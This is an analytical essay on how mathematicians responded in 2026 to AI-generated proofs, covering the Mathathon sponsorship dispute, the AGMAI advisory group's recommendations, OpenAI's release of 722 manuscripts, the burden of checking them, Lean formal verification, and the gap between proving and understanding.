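The Mathathon's website still listed Anthropic as a top sponsor when McKay wrote. Quanta reports that Anthropic and the organisers "mutually decided to part ways" shortly after OpenAI left. The Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, a nonprofit led by the mathematician Terence Tao, and XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm, then provided money and logistical help.

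Quanta doesn't report the reasons for this decision or who first suggested it. The article quotes Tao and one of the organisers but nobody from Anthropic, so "mutually" may be the organisers' description, though Anthropic may well have agreed with it.

The open letter had made the same charges against both companies, and Anthropic had been the first to promise $1 million. But Anthropic was under less pressure that week. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge was one of the two people questioning OpenAI's conduct in the Navier–Stokes dispute. This could explain why Anthropic didn't leave at once.

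It doesn't explain why Anthropic left later, when the contest was becoming much less controversial. Some critics may have made their support conditional on excluding AI companies, or the organisers may have wanted a clean start. Anthropic may also have been less interested in a contest about new proofs of old theorems. Little evidence favours one of these explanations over the others. The two companies differed mostly in how they withdrew. OpenAI announced its decision publicly while talks were beginning, whereas Anthropic seems to have settled the matter privately with the students.

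### The Advisory Group

Roberts had written that OpenAI wanted to engage more with mathematicians, and this produced a result within eleven days. On September 21, nine mathematicians announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

OpenAI first approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They declined and organised an independent group instead, according to one of them, Melanie Matchett Wood, in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026). Wood said they "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be able to advise any company. The group's own announcement is gentler, saying that the mathematicians made this choice in agreement with OpenAI.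 The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have agreed to an independent group after failing to get a board of its own.

Another member, Martin Hairer, said OpenAI's approach was a response to the Fields medallists' declaration of September 11, so it seems to have had little to do with the Mathathon. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of results from its internal model, and student contests were not on the agenda.

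The other members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil and Edward Witten. Gowers had praised OpenAI's unit-distance proof in May, but Wood had criticised it for missing citations, so OpenAI had little reason to expect that everyone in the group would be an admirer.

### How independent the group was

*Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the group works. OpenAI did not initially contact all nine members. The members are unpaid, and nobody else takes part in their conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study provides technical, legal and communications support. The members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from what Hairer calls "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

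These are good safeguards against the usual ways a company influences its advisers. OpenAI still had a lot of influence over the subject, because the first task concerned results that the company held and most mathematicians had not seen. The members wrote that OpenAI "report" having the results, which suggests that the members had not checked them.

OpenAI also said in advance that the group would not be responsible for advising the company on how to pace its internal progress in mathematics, according to a passage from OpenAI's statement in a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The members could still give unsolicited advice and choose new members themselves.

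Hairer acknowledged that nine people could not represent the whole field, that AI companies could ignore them, and that it would be "very naïve" to think the companies wouldn't use the group's statements for publicity. The headline of the InternetUA report credits OpenAI with creating the group, which is a small example of the publicity problem. It may just be careless journalism, since OpenAI's own statement calls the group independent. According to another InternetUA report, which retells an article in The Verge, some mathematicians, including a member of the group, found the way it was formed confusing.

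Hairer joined anyway, mainly because he thought mathematicians could not refuse to explain good practice and then complain about bad practice. He had endorsed the declaration, which called for the companies and the mathematical community to address these issues urgently, and felt it would be hypocritical to turn down the first chance to do so. He also expected a refusal would let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".

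In a comment under Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that the companies' problem was a lack of advice. He argued that they could easily have hired mathematicians to help if they had been at all interested in academic standards. He thought it would be better for mathematicians to organise themselves and work out what the new tools mean for them.

OpenAI mentioned in its September 21 statement that it already employed mathematicians, and they would have known that a paper needs citations and a readable proof. Poor presentation was therefore more likely due to the company's priorities than to ignorance. But outside advisers can publish their advice, which employees usually can't, and everyone can then see whether the company follows it.

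### The group's first advice

AGMAI published its recommendations on September 29, after receiving over 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. AGMAI says a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them, meaning more than supported any alternative, but possibly fewer than half.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that AI companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that the wider scientific community cannot use. This request was not about presentation, and it came very close to the question of pace, on which OpenAI had said it wasn't seeking advice. AGMAI put it first, eight days after the launch, which is good evidence that the group was independent.

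The rest of the document is for companies that carry on regardless. If a mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the usual preprint, journal submission and talks. If nobody yet understands the proof, including the people who prompted the model, AGMAI says the company should cite earlier work, even if the model found the same ideas independently, and have a model rewrite the proof as a normal paper. AGMAI wanted companies to do this work before release rather than leave it to mathematicians afterwards.

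AGMAI also wanted the companies to pay for the work of understanding the results, but it wanted existing nonprofit institutions, not the companies or AGMAI itself, to decide who gets the money. If a company decided, it could steer mathematicians towards whatever its model had happened to prove.

AGMAI asked companies to stop, but it also told those with significant results to release them as soon as possible. Withholding a proof can do harm, since other people may be spending years on the same problem.

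### What OpenAI did in October

OpenAI published 722 manuscripts a week later, on October 6. In the accompanying statement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said it had consulted AGMAI and drawn on its recommendations. The table compares AGMAI's advice with what OpenAI reported doing.

| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's account of the October 6 release |
| --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | It is important to continue |
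| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository and was looking into alternatives |
| Write formal proofs where possible | It supplied Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time and the cost | It published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
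| Explain how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | It published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Cite earlier work and write readable papers | It promised to improve both in future releases |
| Fund human understanding through nonprofits | It promised workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI followed a fair amount of the technical advice, given that it had only a week. The statistics on attempted problems are especially useful, because a list of successes alone makes a model look more reliable than it is. But ten summaries are very few for 372 problems, when AGMAI had asked for one with each result. OpenAI also put off much of the work on citations and exposition, despite plenty of warning. Wood had raised the problem in May, and in September she told the Crimson that AI output "often includes plagiarism".

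The Association for Human Mathematics objected to the whole release the next day. AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the "central premise" of AGMAI's advice, which was a request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. AHM called the release of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

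The charge is right about the request. AGMAI had asked OpenAI to stop, and OpenAI did not agree to. Its statement linked to the recommendations but didn't mention the request. Someone who read only the statement would probably have thought the advisers were happier with the company than they were, which is the sort of thing Hairer had predicted.

"Central premise" is a little strong, however, since most of AGMAI's document is about how to release results. Publishing the manuscripts was also consistent with AGMAI's advice to release existing results quickly. At least some of them were older than the advice, since two papers on the Kakeya conjecture that Quanta links to are dated September 23 and 24. What OpenAI said it would do next conflicts more clearly with AGMAI's document.

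OpenAI defended further testing by saying that it wanted to release the model to scientists and needed to evaluate it on mathematics to develop better tools for them. Releasing the model would meet part of AGMAI's objection, which was about models that other researchers can't use. But OpenAI didn't explain why it had to use problems that mathematicians were working on. It could test a model on unpublished questions whose answers a few experts already know. Such a test would be less impressive, and perhaps less informative for a model that can solve problems no human has solved, but nobody would lose a research project to it.

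OpenAI engaged more with mathematicians after September 10 and changed some of its practices as a result, but it was much less willing to let them influence which problems it worked on. This makes AHM's call to stop cooperating understandable, although Hairer's approach had at least produced public standards and some useful disclosures within about two weeks. Mathematicians who refused to talk to OpenAI would have had to rely on its wish for their approval, which had not been enough to make it cite their papers properly.

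On October 15, five weeks after OpenAI left the Mathathon, the contest's two original AI sponsors, OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the Simons Foundation in an effort to pay for the evaluation of AI-produced research. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented OpenAI's share as an attempt to deal with the backlash. OpenAI's contribution also fits AGMAI's advice to fund this work through an established nonprofit, provided that the foundation decides who receives the money. According to EconoTimes, the $15 million total covers both funding and other resources, so it may not all be cash.

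## Who checks the proofs that AI produces

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* uses the term "slop mathematics" without defining it, but the sentences that follow make its meaning fairly clear. Slop is mathematics that an AI model generated in a hurry and that the people releasing it have not checked carefully, so others have to. It can be correct, but the people releasing it don't know whether it is.

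A false proof, which contains at least one step that doesn't follow, is different from slop. Experienced mathematicians sometimes publish false proofs after years of careful work.

A proof can also be correct but almost unreadable. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), by Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof, describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof this way. They wrote that there seemed to be little doubt about the result, because OpenAI had supplied a formal proof, but they called the ordinary-language version "mostly incomprehensible". A correct proof may also fail to cite the work it builds on, which was Melanie Matchett Wood's complaint about the unit-distance paper in May.

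These faults need different repairs. An expert has to find the false step, someone who understands the proof has to rewrite it, and someone who knows the literature has to add the citations. Somebody has to read a hasty manuscript to find out how much of this work it needs, if any.

### The letter's argument, step by step

The signatories' argument about checking has three premises and a conclusion:

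1. Contestants will produce AI-generated results very quickly.
2. Many of them will lack the expertise to check those results.
3. The rules don't oblige them to publish on arXiv.
4. Therefore mathematicians outside the contest will have to check the results, without pay.

The teams would certainly have produced text quickly, but solutions are harder to produce. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave a stronger, unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Teams using public models would probably have done worse. A lower success rate doesn't help the organisers much, though, because readers still have to check a failed proof if the team hasn't noticed that it failed.

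In February, mathematicians set ten problems for AI. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on its attempts at them, concedes that the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". If a company that employs mathematicians needs expert review, second-year students surely do too.

The defence before judges only partly addresses this concern. A student can follow every step the model presents and still miss a false step, especially one that looks like a standard fact from a subject the student has never studied.

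The premise about publication adds little to this argument, since an unpublished proof takes up no one else's time. The second round, as the home page describes it, largely supports the letter's conclusion, because prizes would not have been awarded until outsiders had verified the results. Only the six-month version of the round would have moved much of the work back to the students.

The conclusion also assumes, though the signatories didn't say so, that outsiders would *have* to check. Nobody can order a mathematician to read a proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described the options in October, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which retells a report in The Verge. A mathematician can read work that may be wrong, wait for other people to read it, or wait for a formal proof. The wait matters very little if the problem is minor, but a lot if the mathematician's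 own research depends on the answer. So the pressure to check grows with the importance of the result, and most of what a hundred teams produced in a weekend would probably have been easy to ignore.

### How much work a hundred manuscripts would be

The signatories didn't estimate the burden, so this estimate uses invented but plausible figures. Suppose each team produced one manuscript and one referee checked it. The checking would take 500 hours in total at 5 hours per manuscript, 4,000 at 40 hours, and 20,000 at 200 hours (five full working weeks). One person working 1,700 hours a year would need between three and a half months and almost twelve years.

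A mixture is more realistic than any single figure, since many bad proofs fail quickly and a few long ones take weeks:

| Type of manuscript | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has a mistake that an expert soon finds | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Needs a careful reading | 30 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Long or very technical | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| All | 100 | | 3,500 |

That is about two years of full-time work. It would come to less than five hours each if divided equally among the letter's 771 signatories, but only a few specialists can check a given technical paper at a reasonable speed, and they would get nearly all of the work.

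On these figures, the ten hardest manuscripts account for more than half the work. Judges who rejected all sixty bad proofs at the defence would save outsiders only 300 hours, or 9%. That low figure depends heavily on the assumption that bad proofs are quick to refute, and Wood had warned in May that AI models are good at producing wrong proofs that convince people. If each of the sixty took 40 hours to refute, the total would rise to 5,600 hours, and the judges would save outsiders 2,400 of them.

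Paying referees $100 an hour for the 3,500 hours would cost $350,000, a little over a sixth of the list price of the credits. The organisers could reasonably have required the sponsors to give that much in cash, since other people had to verify the contest's results.

### What a formal proof leaves to people

With a formal proof, referees can skip most of the line-by-line reading, but they still have to confirm that the Lean file states the right theorem. There is also a small risk of a bug in Lean itself, whose developers had to fix one this summer.

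Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog that Buzzard hosts, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a theorem can be misstated in Lean. The theorem is that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3 and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so an author who carelessly writes "natural number" for "positive whole number" gets a false statement, since $0^3+0^3=0^3$. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. Accidentally adding a condition that no numbers meet is more dangerous, because the statement becomes trivially true and Lean will accept a proof from which mathematicians learn nothing.

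An expert can usually spot such slips in a short statement, but some statements are very long. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions are right was that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

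Running the check can also take more memory than a reviewer's computer has. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A Mathathon team's proof would presumably have been much shorter.

Formal proofs could still have helped the contest a great deal, because authors can now produce them themselves. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes formalising two joint papers within a month early in 2026, with AI models writing the code. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same with their own papers. Taylor had little programming experience but found that, after about ten hours of classes, he could check confidently that the formal version was faithful.

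The Mathathon's teams would have had ample AI credits to formalise their proofs in Lean, so the organisers could have required a Lean file for any result that advanced to the second round. Referees would then have needed to check only the statement, and the teams would have been responsible for getting their own proofs verified. However, Taylor was an expert on the mathematics in question, and a student might miss a subtle error in a definition. The rule might also have been too demanding for problems in areas that Lean's library covers poorly.

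Lean doesn't help with the other repairs. It will accept a proof that no human can follow, and it can't detect whether an idea came from somebody else's paper. Even the formal code may need cleaning up before anyone can build on it. In February, Math, Inc. used AI to finish a formal proof about packing spheres that a group of mathematicians was already working on. Avigad and colleagues report that the group found it easier to discard the code and rewrite it properly, with plenty of help from AI.

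### The release of October 6

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts on 372 problems are the closest thing to a test of the argument, since the original Mathathon never took place. The two projects were similar in cost. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that the computing for an average result was worth between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, a range that includes the contest's $2 million. But OpenAI used a better model, and nobody had to defend the papers before judges.

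By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts and repaired 14, so only 2.4% had known errors. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse, invalidated an argument in one manuscript. Two others used a construction that depended on that argument, so OpenAI withdrew all three on October 7. Leech and colleagues call the 14 repairs normal for research at this level. The true share of manuscripts with errors must be higher, because specialists can't have read more than a fraction of them in four days.

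The withdrawals also show how one mistake can spread through a large release. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new papers in the same release, neither confirmed at the time, so a referee would have to read all three to be sure of it.

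None of the three withdrawn papers had a formal proof. This is only weak evidence that formal proofs prevented errors, since all three contain the same mistake and more than half of all the papers had no formal proof.

According to Signal Desk, OpenAI says that 300 main results among the 719 remaining manuscripts, or 42%, have Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues also put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Xena puts the share of papers with *some* Lean code at around 45%. Xena also counts 290 theorems with code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

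Some of the formal proofs are very convincing. The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. OpenAI's model proved in a 199-page paper that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so an expert can check the statement in minutes. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said one proof in the release would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026).

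For most of the papers, though, even the easier checks were delayed. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that people had still not done these checks systematically for many papers, though he saw no reason to expect failures.

If the 722 manuscripts took as long to check, on average, as the hundred in the table, checking them all would take about 25,000 hours, or fifteen years of full-time work. Even if the Lean proofs removed all of the work for 42% of the manuscripts, which is a generous assumption, over 14,000 hours would be left.

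### The state of the manuscripts

Readers mainly complained that the papers were hard to understand. Avigad and colleagues called most of the informal write-ups "impenetrable" and said that many differ from their formal versions, sometimes significantly, which makes it harder to use one version to understand the other.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it dismissed at least one of the best-known results as a serious hallucination. This may reflect ChatGPT's limits rather than a flaw in the result. A chatbot used as a referee would probably raise false alarms as well as miss errors.

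Two early signatories of the open letter sent differing first reactions to the blog Proofs and Prompts. One of them, Henry Wilton, named three problems on the list that matter a lot to him in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), and said there were at least ten others. He expected that checking and digesting the proofs would take months, and the write-ups seemed to him to "vary wildly in quality". He also objected that OpenAI had not named any authors or submitted the papers to journals. This matters for checking because a referee can normally question an author, and an editor normally makes sure that someone reads each paper.

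Roman Sauer, by contrast, was "stunned" by how good some of the work was. He found one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative".

Both can be right. Wilton faces months of work because the results are on problems he cares about. He could have ignored them if they had been trivial or obviously wrong. The letter's signatories expected the burden to come from slop, but good results in bad papers seem to create much more work.

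### The protest and the volunteers

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) responded on October 7 with a statement accusing OpenAI of ignoring its advisers. AHM also rejected the company's claim that the release advances mathematics, writing, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

Many people on social media mocked that sentence, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagined G. H. Hardy asking who had requested the pages of strange formulas that Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician, sent him. Aaronson added that AHM's members don't speak for all mathematicians, though he agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

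The sentence is a weak objection to proving theorems, because hardly anyone asks for a theorem before somebody proves it. It makes more sense as a point about obligation. Mathematicians who didn't ask for 722 manuscripts have no duty to check them, and OpenAI had no right to count on their help. Ramanujan's formulas took other mathematicians decades to work through, but he was one man without a research staff. OpenAI could have paid people to do much of this work before the release. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released earlier in the year, presented only ten results.

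AHM's claim that the release doesn't advance mathematics is harder to defend. Some of the results already have computer-checked proofs, and specialists such as Kontorovich and Sauer plainly thought they had learned something important.

On October 24, four other mathematicians invited the public, in a post on Terence Tao's blog, to join a volunteer project to repair the papers (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *oai-math-revised*). They said that OpenAI's write-ups can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations, and they set up a shared online collection for improved versions. Students, postdocs, professors and enthusiasts can all contribute, and the organisers also asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each field.

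The project closely fits the prediction in the letter. A company released AI-generated mathematics in a hurry, and within three weeks outsiders were volunteering to tidy it up. The signatories had complained that such labour is "uncompensated, uncredited, and unacknowledged", and the announcement doesn't mention any payment. The Simons Foundation's joint effort with OpenAI and Anthropic may provide money, but it came only after the release and the protests.

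The prediction was less accurate about the quality of the mathematics. The signatories had written that mathematicians sometimes have to "discredit entirely" what AI companies announce, but very few of the 372 solutions were entirely discredited in the weeks after the release. The signatories also wrote mostly about verification, whereas the volunteers are mainly rewriting proofs and adding references. Lean can do much of the verification. AI models may be able to help with the rewriting, but someone who understands the subject still has to decide whether the new version is better.

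The release can't show whether undergraduates would have flooded mathematics with unchecked proofs. A hundred teams would have produced far fewer papers, on less important problems, and would have had to explain them to a panel. A referee with a question could also have reached the students more easily than the unnamed people who wrote OpenAI's papers.

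## Whether a fast proof adds to mathematical understanding

A proof can pass every check and still leave mathematicians with little idea of why the theorem is true. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* doubted that the contest would help anyone understand mathematics, arguing that forty hours is not enough time to "deeply understand, solve, and communicate a problem". It also called the claim that AI can solve conjectures faster than people "empirically dubious". That doubt about AI's speed is now out of date, but the argument about the forty hours doesn't depend on it.

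### How fast AI solves conjectures

The speed claim was already doubtful when the letter came out. In May a model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on September 8, and the model behind it had begun training on August 28, so it found the proof in eleven days at most.

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the models found the proof on October 18 and a Lean version followed a day later. The result implies that the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the smallest space in which a needle can turn around, is true in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

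On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The problem was 167 years old and probably the most famous in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's on the same day. Alpöge's own timeline of the Riemann work covers 41 days, from an OpenAI announcement on October 6 to November 16, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

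Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. The projected date on the forecasting site Metaculus was in the 2040s as recently as July and around 2035 just before the announcement. In September, the signatories were no more sceptical than many amateur forecasters.

AI now solves some of the hardest conjectures much faster than people do, but it doesn't beat them on every conjecture. OpenAI's model failed on more than nine in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems the company gave it. Alpöge also wrote that he guided Claude to the right setting before it "far outpaced" him. And the May and September results came from OpenAI's internal models, whereas the Mathathon's contestants would have used public ones.

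The signatories also called the idea that AI is faster "motivated". AI companies do gain when people believe it, which was a good reason to check it carefully.

### What the forty hours were for

The signatories thought 40 hours was too short for three jobs, and a faster model mainly shortens one of them, solving the problem. If Claude had found a proof in the first hour, a team would have had 39 hours left to study it. That might be enough for a three-page argument in an area the team already knew, so the signatories' claim is too broad to cover every problem. But 39 hours would be far too little for a long proof, and the teams would not have known beforehand which kind they would get.

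Fast solving can also remove some of the learning. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, gives an example from his own childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove the simplest case of Fermat's Last Theorem, that two positive cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote out cubes and looked at the gaps between them:

- The cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64, 125.
- The gaps are 7, 19, 37, 61.
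- The gaps between those are 12, 18, 24.
- The gaps between those are 6 and 6.

He discovered by experiment that $n$th powers always end in a constant sequence like this, and that the constant is $n!$ (for cubes, $3\times2\times1=6$). This never led him to a proof of Fermat's theorem. But when teachers later introduced him to difference sequences, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise. He could have learned at once from a chatbot that Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, and he might then have stopped experimenting.

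In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes a similar loss in libraries, where people who went to a shelf for one book often found a more useful one beside it. People who look things up online no longer have that experience, and Gans never tried the "look around" feature that libraries offered as a substitute. His comparison suggests that people may give up a valued way of making discoveries without missing it much. A mathematician who never explores a neighbouring subject wouldn't know what they had missed.

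In *Free Inquiry in Mathematics* (2026), Thomas Sinclair of Purdue University argues that inquiry need not be long or deep to be worth defending. He defends the person who turns a question over for ten minutes, asks a machine what happens and then drops it. This is a good answer to the signatories' statement that producing AI-generated mathematics on very short timescales "does not add value to our community". A student could enjoy the weekend and learn something without understanding any problem deeply. The argument is less help to the original Mathathon, because such casual inquiry doesn't usually lead to an announced theorem, and the organisers asked teams to solve open problems and offered prizes for the results.

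### What mathematicians mean by understanding

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish logical proofs from intelligible ones. They define a logical proof as one that a machine can check without understanding the argument. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to other experts, connect with what they already know and use to make progress. In the past, nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so mathematicians seldom got one kind without the other. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

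A chessboard puzzle shows the difference between proving a result and understanding it. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners of the board are removed. A computer can search through the possible arrangements and report that none works, but a reader of that result learns only the answer.

Each domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other, and the dominoes can't fit. This argument also works on a board of any even size, where the computer would have to start its search again. It also shows that the obstacle disappears if one removes a black square and a white one instead.

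Sanderson asks for more than this. What he calls a "motivated explanation" should answer the question "how would you think of that?" Proofs usually begin with definitions, but a motivated explanation introduces a new idea only after the reader has seen the problem it addresses. Unlike a proof, it can start from a natural mistake and correct it. It should also make clear why the theorem was worth asking about. For the chessboard, one might begin by placing dominoes by hand, notice that the last two uncovered squares always have the same colour, and wonder why.

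Explanations are harder to reward than proofs because nobody can check them mechanically. Sanderson admits that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", but he thinks readers can still judge them clearly enough by asking whether it is obvious where each new idea came from. His main example of good work is *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a reference book edited by Gowers. Gowers estimated that editing it took half his working time for about five years, and said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal.

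De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave mathematicians an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. The distinction is partly a choice of words, since most people would call a problem solved once someone has proved the result. They don't dismiss formal proof, and they point out that mathematicians have also struggled with arguments that conveyed a grand idea but lacked complete proofs. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained that the lack of a complete proof had made a famous theorem of William Thurston's "a roadblock rather than an inspiration."

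### The Riemann hypothesis without an explanation

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest large example so far. The hypothesis is a statement about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but it has a direct consequence for prime numbers. Mathematicians have a standard estimate for how many primes there are up to $x$. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is wrong by less than

$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi}$$

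once $x$ is above about 2,700. For $x=10^{24}$ this is an error of about two trillion at most, in a count of about 18 sextillion primes.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Volunteers and developers confirmed it in about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in it and said they looked forward to work that would help explain its ideas.

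Reading the code is not a practical way to find those ideas. Reading one line a second without sleep would take 197 days, and someone who read for forty hours at that pace would get through less than 1% of it. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading that version at two minutes a page would take more than four years of full-time work.

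The proof is partly understood, however. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on a simpler version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated at least $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then $mN\le D$. So $N$ is at most $D/m$, and for a fixed $D$, a larger $m$ gives a tighter bound.

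Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Alpöge writes that ideas from a simpler setting led him and Claude to try a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating the repetition. Claude suggested using about $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or a thousand links for the numbers up to a million. A number theorist can learn something from this sketch, but it is still far from showing which parts of the 17 million lines matter. Alpöge expects that other people will soon simplify the argument massively.

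Some mathematicians would rather read a human attempt. Alessandro Maria Masullo has been working on a different proof in a 940-page manuscript. On November 20, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, wrote that a "merely-a-thousand page" attempt, apparently Masullo's, had been holding up under review, and preferred it to the "inscrutable" AI proof. Mowshowitz is less hopeful, noting that Masullo himself says the manuscript has many problems and is far from ready. Readers could still learn more from a flawed manuscript than from 17 million correct lines, but they couldn't rely on the manuscript's conclusion.

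Knowing only that the Riemann hypothesis is true is also useful, because mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming it, and those theorems now hold without that assumption. People can use them without understanding Alpöge's proof, but they can't yet apply its ideas to other problems. Aaronson made this point about OpenAI's October results, predicting that mathematicians who understood them could do "all sorts of new things" with the ideas, some of them practical.

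Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton take a much harder line. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that proof is a social process, in which people come to believe a theorem only after others have read it, criticised it and used it in their own work. In November, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) applied this argument to OpenAI's October manuscripts in *The Industrialization of Noise*, calling the product of solving without understanding "dead logical artifacts". They are right that human attention is limited. But two days after the date on their paper, Alpöge released a proof that specialists came to believe almost at once, although nobody had read it through. People still had to inspect the statement and compare the results of different checkers, but this social process was very different from the one DeMillo and Lipton had described. Their thesis explains how mathematicians come to understand a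 theorem better than it explains how they come to believe it.

### The medallists' declaration

Mathematicians had started to organise a response to AI well before the Mathathon. The working group behind the Leiden Declaration published its recommendations in June and invited others to sign. The 25 Fields medallists published their declaration, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", on September 11 and also invited others to sign. Tao regretted that the medallists had not consulted as widely as the Leiden group. The medallists had been discussing the text for only about a week and decided the matter was too urgent to wait.

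The medallists argue roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians value famous problems because solving one has been a reliable sign of new insight, which others then simplify and teach.
2. Solving problems is therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.
3. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks, and often announce solutions without a proper write-up, an account of the new methods or citations.
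4. Ideas that no mathematician develops and passes on never become "fully alive".
5. So the companies' goals and those of mathematicians are severely misaligned, and mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

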